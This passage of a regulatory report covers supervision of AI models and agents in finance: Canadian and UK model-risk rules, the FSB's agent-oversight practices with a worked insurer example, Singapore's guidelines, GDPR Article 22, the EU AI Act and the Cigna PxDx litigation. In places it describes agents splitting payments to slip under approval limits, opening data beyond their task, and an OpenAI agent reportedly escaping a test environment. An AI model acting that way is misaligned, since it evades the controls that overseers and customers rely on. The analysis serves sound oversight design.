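Seasonal workers can now find cheaper loans elsewhere, while salaried borrowers are charged too little for their risk. If salaried borrowers come to make up three quarters of the $200 million, the true average risk rises to 6% and the lender needs a provision of $4.8 million, but its model still calculates $4 million.

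To catch this, the lender has to compare results group by group, for long enough that customers have time to leave and borrowers to default. OSFI sets no period for this either. A project team that disbands a month after the switch would miss these later departures and defaults, and would report that the retirement caused no problems.

### The UK's principles for a model that is failing but still in use

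British supervisors say less than OSFI about retiring models and more about the period before retirement, when a bank keeps using a model it knows is faulty. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, but the principles cover only banks, building societies and certain investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each firm names a senior manager accountable for model risk and assesses itself against the principles every year.

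In April 2026, the US agencies cut back their guidance, while the PRA made only a small clarification to SS1/23. *LIAF01/26* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026) explains that meeting the principles is not a condition of getting that permission.

The PRA defines an exception as using a model without approval or validation, using it outside its purpose, or continuing to use it when it persistently breaches its performance measures or its results do not match real outcomes. Exceptions to the rules on use should be temporary and need senior management's support. The firm sets a maximum tolerance for poor performance in advance. It should also consider restricting a model when a serious breach is likely but has not yet happened, for example by banning one use and allowing the rest.

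A firm may also correct a model's output by hand. The PRA calls this a post-model adjustment, a term that includes overrides. The firm has to justify each material adjustment, show results with and without it, and set criteria for removing it. If it keeps making the same adjustment, it should consider whether the model needs rebuilding.

The PRA also wants firms to work out how an adjustment to one model affects the models it feeds, and to tell the owners of those models. At the hypothetical lender, the credit team might add one percentage point to every score because it expects a recession, raising the average from 5% to 6%. If the provisioning team didn't know this and added another point for the same recession, the provision would be $5.6 million instead of $4.8 million. Retiring a model creates a related risk, because an adjustment designed for the old score can stay in the software and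 distort the new one.

The PRA asks firms to test material changes that build up over time in models that recalibrate themselves. This would cover the model that crept up by 0.2 points a month.

SS1/23 has no sequence of steps for withdrawal like OSFI's, but it does have firms keep decommissioned models in the inventory, partly because knowing why a model was dropped can help the people who build the next one. The old model can also serve as a challenger, whose results the firm compares with those of the model in use.

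### What firms objected to in Canada

OSFI published firms' comments on the draft along with its replies. It agreed to leave pension plans out of the final guideline but made few other substantive concessions.

| What firms said | How OSFI replied |
|---|---|
| The definition of a model is too broad | Kept it broad, but only models that carry risk need to be in the inventory |
| Twelve months to prepare is too short; allow three years | Set the date at 1 May 2027 |
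| Validating hundreds of models would be onerous; how often is enough? | Set no frequency; the risk rating should drive it |
| Allow time to validate a supplier's update after it goes live | No grace period, but a firm's exceptions policy may permit limited use before validation is complete |
| Some suppliers will not share enough documentation | No allowance; each institution must make sure it gets what it needs |
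| Would parallel runs be better than rules for models no longer in use? | Parallel runs are useful, but institutions should still keep the old model for a defined period |

The law firm Osler also criticised the draft's definitions for covering activities with no meaningful risk, and for treating AI that only generates content like AI that makes predictions or recommendations. It pointed out that US and British guidance was narrower. The gap with the United States has since widened. But OSFI's approach has an advantage, because the rules-based payment agent that probably falls outside the US definition of a model would probably count as one in Canada and get a rating.

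The replies on suppliers are harder to defend. A bank that rents a large AI model often cannot inspect it, delay its updates or make the supplier provide documents, and OSFI in effect tells it to cope anyway. Still, a grace period would have let an unchecked update make decisions about customers, and the exceptions policy at least requires someone to limit what the update can do in the meantime. OSFI had a stronger case on parallel runs. A lender that runs the old and new scores side by side for a month learns how they differ that month, but it needs the old score to explain a provision that jumps six months later.

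OSFI may go further on AI. Its October 2026 risk update focused on frontier AI and the need for stronger governance, controls and testing, according to CityNews' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). In Torys' *Q&A With OSFI Superintendent Peter Routledge* (2026), published a month later, Routledge said that OSFI had so far tried not to get in the way of institutions adopting AI, but was now starting to ask whether their internal use of it needed minimum safety standards.

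## Approval rules for AI agents: the Financial Stability Board and Singapore

OSFI gives much more detail on models that produce a score than on agents that act on one. The Financial Stability Board covers agents more fully in its sound practices, which it published as a draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The twelve practices are for financial institutions of every type, and the tenth deals with human oversight.

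The Financial Stability Board describes the practices as a menu and does not intend them as an international standard. A small firm may use only the practices that are relevant to it. Under the tenth practice, the amount of oversight depends on how material and risky a use case is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

### Limits on what an agent may do

In the draft, the Board suggested that institutions prohibit an agent from taking some actions and require a person's approval for others, including high-risk actions and any step outside the agent's original scope.

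Software can easily detect a payment above $5,000. Actions outside an agent's scope are harder to catch, because an agent that has misunderstood its job may not recognise that it has exceeded its scope. Institutions can prevent many such actions by withholding access. The Board recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent, and any sub-agents it starts, only the permissions their tasks require.

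The Board also suggested limiting an agent's contact with outside data, systems and other agents until the institution is confident that the agent can handle them safely. Staff can check this by trying to make the agent break its limits, and by testing how it behaves with other agents before and after launch.

Payments get further controls, especially if the money belongs to customers. Transactions above a certain value need approval from one person or from two (dual authorisation). The Board lets each institution set that value. The institution may also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to send the money.

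An agent bought from a supplier may not allow for all this. The Board therefore wants buyers to check beforehand how far the supplier designed the system for effective oversight, and how much human oversight the supplier provides when it releases a new version.

### One repair bill, from invoice to record

Suppose a motor insurer lets an agent pay garages for repairs. The agent reads each bill, checks it against the claim and prepares the payment. It may pay up to $5,000 without approval. One claims handler must approve anything larger, and two must approve anything above $25,000. The agent may never change a garage's bank details.

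A bill for $7,200 arrives with a new account number. The agent cannot change the account, so it passes the bill to the supplier records team, which has until the end of the day to deal with it. An employee calls the garage on the number already on file, confirms that it has changed banks and updates the account.

The agent then prepares the payment, which goes to a claims handler because it is above $5,000. She notices that the bill includes $1,000 for a windscreen that was cracked before the accident. She overrides the agent's figure and releases $6,200 under her own login. The payment system rejects any release above $5,000 from the agent's login, so the limit applies even if the agent does not follow its instructions.

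The Board suggested that institutions record an agent's reasoning for each decision it makes alone, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. In this case, the log shows that the agent accepted a bill if the items added up to the total, and never compared the items with the accident report. The handler corrected one bill, but the agent has been applying the same test to bills below $5,000 that nobody checks, so the insurer now has to review those.

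The log may also show that the agent opened files it did not need, such as the driver's medical records. The Board treats unusual access as a possible sign that an agent is exceeding its task or that someone is misusing it. It accepts that such logs do not fully explain the agent's behaviour, but they help staff to override or stop the agent, or to answer a customer's appeal.

If the $5,000 limit applies to each payment separately, an agent told to settle bills quickly could split the $7,200 into two payments of $3,600, neither of which needs approval. It could do this without trying to evade the limit, because splitting the bill is the fastest way to settle it. The insurer can prevent this by applying the limit to the total for each claim.

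### Choosing what triggers approval

The insurer's agent handles 2,000 bills a day, worth $2.91 million in all. Each review takes a handler six minutes, and the ten bills above $25,000 need two reviews each. The table shows what the insurer gets for its staff time at different limits.

| Approval needed above | Bills reviewed a day | Staff hours a day | Share of the money reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
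| $5,000 | 120 | 13 | 48% |
| $1,000 | 600 | 61 | 81% |
| $0 | 2,000 | 201 | 100% |

With a limit of $5,000, handlers see 6% of the bills, which account for almost half the money. Lowering the limit to $1,000 adds 48 hours of work a day, and most of the additional bills are probably fine. But a fraudster who has learned about the $5,000 limit will send bills for $4,900, which handlers won't see unless the limit is lowered.

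The insurer could instead review bills that show signs of risk, such as a new payee account. If 30 of the bills below $5,000 each day went to accounts the insurer had never paid, reviewing them would take three hours. This would catch a fraudster's first bill, whatever its amount, if the handler recognised it as false.

The Board moved in this direction in October. Its draft already contained approval checkpoints for high-risk actions. In the final version, the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The Board also said that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk use cases, a point it added to the final version. It said it had strengthened the recommendations on agents because of the comments it received, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct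 risks and controls.

Risk-based triggers are harder to maintain than a limit on value. Somebody has to decide which signs matter, and fraudsters adapt to those too. Checking a random sample of the bills that set off no trigger would show the insurer what it is missing, much as U.S. Bank's tests did before the bank stopped them.

### Moving from one form of oversight to another

An institution can also change the form of oversight while an agent is in use. In the draft, the Board suggested setting triggers for such changes in advance, based on performance or on a user's request. An agent might run with a human on the loop until its accuracy falls below a set level, and then pass its cases to people automatically.

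Suppose that each week the insurer checks a random sample of 200 bills that the agent paid without approval, and requires approval for every bill if more than six are wrong. One bad week would then raise the daily review work from 13 hours to 201. If the insurer has only enough handlers for 13 hours a day, each review gets about 23 seconds, far less than the hypothetical lender's overstretched staff had.

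The trigger therefore has to reduce the agent's work as well. The Board's draft lists restricting a system to lower-risk areas until the concerns abate as one possible response to poor performance. The insurer could let the agent keep paying for fixed-price windscreen replacements, send the largest repair bills to handlers and let the rest wait. Garages will complain about the delay, so the insurer should decide beforehand what evidence it needs before it restores the agent's authority. Otherwise it will probably restore that authority just to clear the backlog.

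The Board wants staff who did not help design or develop a system to monitor it after launch. They should find it easier to shut an agent down, because they have less reason to defend it.

A fall in accuracy should not be the only reason to review an agent's limits. In the final text, the Board says that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). For example, an insurer that set its limits when the agent could only read bills should review them before letting it email garages, even if the agent has made no mistakes so far, because its record covers only reading bills.

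### Reviewers who approve everything

The Board suggested in June that institutions analyse reviewers' behaviour and investigate those who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggested investigating cases where reviewers override an agent so often, or in such a way, that the agent appears to be pursuing the wrong aims.

An insurer cannot tell from a 100% approval rate alone whether a handler has missed errors. Suppose she approves 600 bills in a row. If 1% of the bills that reach her are wrong, the chance that all 600 were correct is 0.99^600, or about one in 400, so she has almost certainly missed some errors. But if only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 0.999^600, or about 55%, and she may have missed none.

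An insurer could test whether a claims handler is reading the bills in her queue by adding some with known errors and blocking their payment. A handler who catches only four of 20 is not reading the bills, or has no time to. The Board leaves the method open, but wants institutions to assess whether their reviewers are effective and to use performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. An insurer that pays its handlers by the number of bills they clear rewards volume instead.

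The same habit can weaken dual authorisation. If each of two handlers misses 30% of the bad bills and they judge independently, only 9% get past both. If the second handler approves whatever the first approved, 30% get through, and the insurer pays two handlers for one review. The insurer can reduce this risk by hiding the first handler's decision from the second.

### Why the Board dropped "synthetic employees"

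In the draft, the Board suggested that institutions with growing numbers of agents adapt their human resources controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because banks already know how to give a new employee an identity, a manager, a spending limit and access to certain systems, and how to cancel all of these when the employee leaves. Many institutions have no equivalent routine for software that acts alone.

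The Board removed the suggestion from the final version. Institutions should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they are given in unexpected ways, CNA reported.

The change affects how an institution decides to extend an agent's authority. A manager who sees a new claims handler deal sensibly with 500 small bills has some reason to trust her with larger ones, because she understands that the purpose is to pay for genuine repairs and will probably ask if something looks odd. An agent can get the same 500 bills right because a crude test, such as whether the items add up, happened to work for all of them. Its good record is then weak evidence that it will handle an unusual bill correctly.

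Controls on employees also depend on the limited speed at which people work and on their fear of losing their jobs. An agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a morning, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CNA. The incident had already heightened concern that AI systems could get around their safeguards, but CNA did not list it among the reasons the Board gave for its changes.

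Part of the employee comparison is still useful for retiring agents. The Board's draft separately recommended giving each agent its own identifier, much as OSFI suggests. A bank can then keep a list of the agent's permissions to cancel at retirement, as it does with the accounts it closes when an employee leaves.

### Singapore's guidelines

Ho Hern Shin led the group that prepared the sound practices, according to the press release that the FSB (2026) issued with the draft. Ho is deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial supervisor.

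MAS issued its *Guidelines on AI Risk Management* on 7 October 2026, eight days before the Board's final text. They are more directive than the Board's menu of options. An institution that departs from MAS guidelines does not commit an offence, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses the institution's risk.

In its November 2025 consultation draft, MAS proposed that boards and senior managers oversee AI risk. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. MAS also proposed controls over the whole life of a system, including human oversight, and asked institutions to have enough capable staff.

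The reliance rating is especially relevant to agents. When the motor insurer first introduces its agent, the handlers can take the work back within a day. Two years later, most of them may have left, and the agent would be much harder to stop even though it has not changed. An insurer that rated the agent only at launch would miss this increase in reliance.

Sections 3 and 4 of the final guidelines apply from October 2027, and sections 5 and 6 from October 2028. An institution that starts using an agent in December 2026 could therefore run it for 22 months before all the guidelines apply.

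### Whether people can keep up, and at what cost

The Board warned in June that agents could take actions that stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Requiring approval before an agent acts gives staff time to step in, but it works only for actions that someone thought to make subject to approval. The fault at the motor insurer lay in how the agent tested a bill, a step for which nobody had required approval.

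Human approval also cancels some of the benefit of using an agent. The Board recommends a human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, and lists resource effectiveness as a factor in choosing a form of oversight. Approving every bill would take the motor insurer 201 hours a day, or about 27 handlers working seven and a half hours each, so it might as well not use the agent.

Part of the Board's answer is what it calls "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI monitors other systems and alerts people, who remain in control. The Board says this may become warranted as institutions use AI for more purposes, and that some monitoring may have to be continuous or performed by AI.

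Monitoring software can read all 2,000 of the insurer's bills, but it may miss the same errors as the agent. If the monitor, like the agent, checks only whether the items add up, it will approve every bill that the agent approves. The Board says that comparing one model's output with another's helps most if the second model uses different data or methods. The same should hold for monitors. One that compared each bill with photographs of the damaged car would be more useful to the insurer than a second copy of the agent.

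Industry's main concern was that the practices might become too rigid. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the Board to keep its final report principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. The association also welcomed the Board's recognition that avoiding AI can carry risks. According to PYMNTS, the Board kept that point in October and gave weaker detection of cyber threats as an example.

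The Board strengthened the passages that apply specifically to agents, despite the association's request for technology neutrality. That request has some merit, because the label "agent" is a poor guide to harm, as the OCC showed by comparing a simple payment agent with an advanced drafting tool. However, an agent that chooses its own steps creates a problem that a credit score does not, since nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Risk-based triggers are a reasonable compromise because they let an institution allow an agent to sort documents without approval but require approval when it moves money.

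Institutions can also save money by putting off these arrangements until they know whether an agent is useful. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, found that some had done this with their AI tools. When risks emerged, those firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. They then tried to add governance to systems already in use, which left gaps in accountability.

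## European law on when a person has really decided

Supervisors can recommend that institutions let customers ask for a human review. In the European Union, customers have a legal right to one after many automated decisions, under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that build or use credit-scoring systems. A lender can comply with one law and break the other, because the GDPR covers how a company reached its decision about a particular person, while the AI Act mostly covers whether the people overseeing a system are equipped to do so.

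### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no customer objects.

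A company may still decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company may base an automated decision on health data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health insurer that sets premiums automatically from medical records therefore usually needs explicit consent, even if it can show that its contracts require automation.

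The GDPR bans some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word has long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. Read literally, it would let a lender escape the ban by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they are the closest the EU has to a definition of a real human decision.

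### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong.

SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

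If the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU worked through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
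- **Solely automated.** The parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Because the Court looked for automation in SCHUFA's scoring and for consequences in what the bank did with the score, it did not have to ask whether a bank employee had signed the refusal, and an employee who signed whatever the score implied would not have changed the result.

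Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the Court's reasoning depends on a finding of fact about how the bank behaved. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it 98% of the time and only information at one that follows it 60% of the time. The Court set no threshold between the two. Agencies may also be unable to tell whether they comply, because that depends on how their clients use the scores. An agency could ask its clients to report how often they depart from its scores.

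The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a section of Germany's data protection act authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself rule the scoring illegal. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the section regulated the use of scores but not their production. Without a valid authorisation or another exception, SCHUFA would be breaking the ban.

A lender that calculates its own scores should probably expect the same result if its staff almost always follow them, because the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on there being two companies. Its position is slightly different, though, because the Court was partly trying to close a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. A lender with its own model can explain both the score and the refusal.

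### What a refused customer can find out

When Article 22 applies, the customer is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the CJEU explained what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she could not tell from the score alone why the operator had turned her down.

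The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, but need not hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary of the judgment. A formula would be of little use to most customers. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

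The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would have helped the self-employed plumber whose income the hypothetical lender's model had halved. Suppose he earns €40,000 and the lender tells him it would have approved him at an income of €30,000. He can then see that the lender has the wrong figure, and his complaint alerts the lender to the fault.

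The lender can give such an explanation only if it still has the records, but the GDPR forbids it to keep personal data for longer than it needs. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the score OQ was disputing. A lender that retires a model could keep the records until customers' time to bring a challenge runs out.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" uses. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Motor insurance is not on the list, and neither is claims handling by private health insurers, which some US states regulate directly.

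A credit score stays on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the duties still apply, even where staff make every decision. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as a credit score does. A simple points table may not count as AI at all, but a lender that uses one to refuse people automatically is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

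- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 requires only that an overseer be able to do these things, so a provider can comply even if no customer's staff ever override the system. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may still be prone to it.

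Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. The Act does not specify a time per case or a maximum workload, but a lender that allows its reviewers seven and a half minutes for a 20-minute job would find it hard to argue that it supports them.

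A deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Laws rarely specify when an institution must switch a model off, and this duty is narrow. It would cover a model that discriminates by ethnicity but not one that loses the lender money. The plumber's halved income is a less clear case. The GDPR requires accurate data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the lender would be unwise to assume that the duty doesn't cover this fault.

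The Act treats financial institutions as having met the "monitoring obligation" if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still appoint competent overseers, and the wording suggests that they must also still suspend a dangerous system and notify others. Deployers generally have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

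#### Reporting a serious incident

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report the incident to the authorities once it has established a likely link with the system, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer became aware of the incident, or ten days if someone died. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, which may include some banks, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

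The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A lender that built its own model should therefore stop it and save a copy before anyone repairs the code.

### The dates after the digital omnibus

The duties for credit scoring and insurance pricing were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them by 16 months in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the "digital omnibus". Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the Act.

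| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities under the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older, unchanged systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

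Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that authorities can use their enforcement powers only once their governments have set them up. Although the omnibus did not postpone the article on serious incidents, it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so providers of credit-scoring systems probably have nothing to report under that article until December 2027.

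Under the omnibus, a company that develops both a general-purpose AI model and the high-risk system built on it now generally reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A lender that only uses the system stays under national supervision, usually by its financial supervisor. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's country, which may not be the lender's country.

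Except for those intended for public authorities, high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the Act's duties until someone significantly changes their design. Suppliers may also keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. The exemption gives lenders a reason to keep an ageing model, because its replacement would fall under Articles 14 and 26. If a lender delays retirement for this reason, the customers of its worst models would wait longest for the Act's protection.

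#### Proposed changes to Article 22

A separate part of the omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it is not yet law. The European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a first compromise draft in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. EDRi welcomed the move. In April, a Council note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a second compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

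That compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan because a clerk could have assessed the application. Under the proposed preamble, a lender would not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the Parliament will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two agree.

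### Three arrangements at the hypothetical lender

Suppose the hypothetical lender operates in the EU and calculates its own scores. It refuses a loan when the applicant's estimated chance of default is above 12%, as it is for 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants a month.

#### A clerk who confirms every score

If a clerk confirms all 2,000 refusals without influencing any of them, the decisions are solely automated under the 2018 guidelines. They also follow the score as closely as the bank's decision did in the SCHUFA case. The lender therefore needs one of the three exceptions. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must also offer a review by somebody who can change the result, and a second confirmation by the same clerk would not be enough.

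Even if the lender's employee read every file and happened to agree with the model, the lender would need records of what she read and how long she spent on it, because the GDPR makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A working override button could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but it would not show that she had decided anything. If her manager reprimands staff who use the button, she also lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

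#### A clerk who reopens one in ten

Now the clerk picks 200 of the 2,000 refusals at random, checks the documents and approves 40 of the loans. The lender still refuses 1,960 of the 2,000, or 98%. The clerk has made a real decision about the 200 people whose files she checked, but nobody has looked at the other 1,800. Article 22 protects each applicant separately, so a careful review of one person's file does not protect anyone else.

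Her sample is more useful for finding faults. If she was right about the 40, about 360 of the 1,800 unopened refusals are probably wrong too. Once the lender knows this, it has to look for the cause, and if the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, it may have to suspend the model.

The legal answer is less certain if she looks at all 2,000 files and chooses which to reopen, because leaving a file closed can also be a decision. Reading them would take 667 hours a month at 20 minutes each, or about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, but at the faster pace the lender would struggle to show that she had considered all the relevant data.

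#### A referral band

In its original arrangement, the lender sends the 1,500 applicants who score between 4% and 12% to staff and decides the rest automatically. The score alone decides the cases of the 2,000 applicants above 12%, so they are no better off than with the clerk who confirms everything. The lender again needs an exception for them and for the applicants it approves automatically.

Admitting that these refusals are automated may be the least time-consuming way to comply. If 5% of the 2,000 applicants ask for human intervention, staff would need about 33 hours to review those 100 cases at 20 minutes each. Reviewing every refusal as carefully would take 20 times as long. But applicants who don't know their rights, or have given up, won't ask for a review.

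For the 1,500 people inside the band, the lender should check how closely staff follow the score. If staff approve nearly everyone below 8% and refuse nearly everyone above it, they may have read each file and found that the model was right. More likely, they have replaced the lender's two thresholds with a single one at 8%, and the score again determines the outcome. The lender could test this by hiding the score from staff in a sample of cases and checking whether their decisions still split at about 8%.

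A process can also become solely automated without anyone redesigning it. If the referred share rises to 40% and overstretched staff cope by accepting the score, the lender will be making solely automated decisions about 4,000 people a month, even though it describes these decisions in its own procedures as reviewed by a person.

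## Health insurers and claim denials: approval without review

Patients are suing two large American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, over a similar gap between written procedure and practice. They allege that both insurers promised that clinicians would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, but used software to make those decisions instead.

### Cigna's PxDx

Before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, a nurse typically screens it and a staff doctor, called a medical director, reviews it. Former executives told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that each refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna found it less expensive to pay cheaper claims than to refuse them.

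More than a decade ago, Cigna developed a cheaper way to deny claims. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, drew up a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the diagnoses for which the company would accept each test or procedure. If the diagnosis on a claim did not match the procedure, software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

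The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace. At five minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of 78 doctors working full time for both months.

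Cigna's own estimates suggest why it did not hire those doctors. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected the change to produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, while an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. The saving therefore seems to have depended on doctors not reviewing the claims.

Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient. But a list of procedures and diagnoses leaves out most of what a doctor knows about a patient, so a doctor's review can catch mistakes. Nick van Terheyden had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary".

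Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In a fuller statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna said that the review takes place after treatment, so patients do not lose care, that most pay nothing extra if it denies the claim, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna may be right that PxDx is not AI, since matching a claim against a list takes only very simple software, but this does not show whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

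Cigna argued that its medical directors made the decisions because they used the system. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the insurance plan. Under the order, if a plan promises a medical director's decision, an algorithm cannot make it just because a director "pushes the button". The judge was ruling on whether to dismiss the case, so he had to assume that the patients' account was true. Their account of how Cigna's doctors worked is still an allegation.

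The judge made one finding from evidence, in Cigna's favour, that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. According to one of its medical officers, Cigna sends a separate letter after each PxDx denial, and it had sent none to these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, which patients may well find hard to get because they cannot see how an insurer handled their claims.

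Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. On 30 October they asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had already set a trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna also faces a class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

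### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second dispute concerns Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Many of them get their benefits through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers such as UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handles requests for care after a hospital stay, for instance in a skilled nursing facility. Its program nH Predict estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients.

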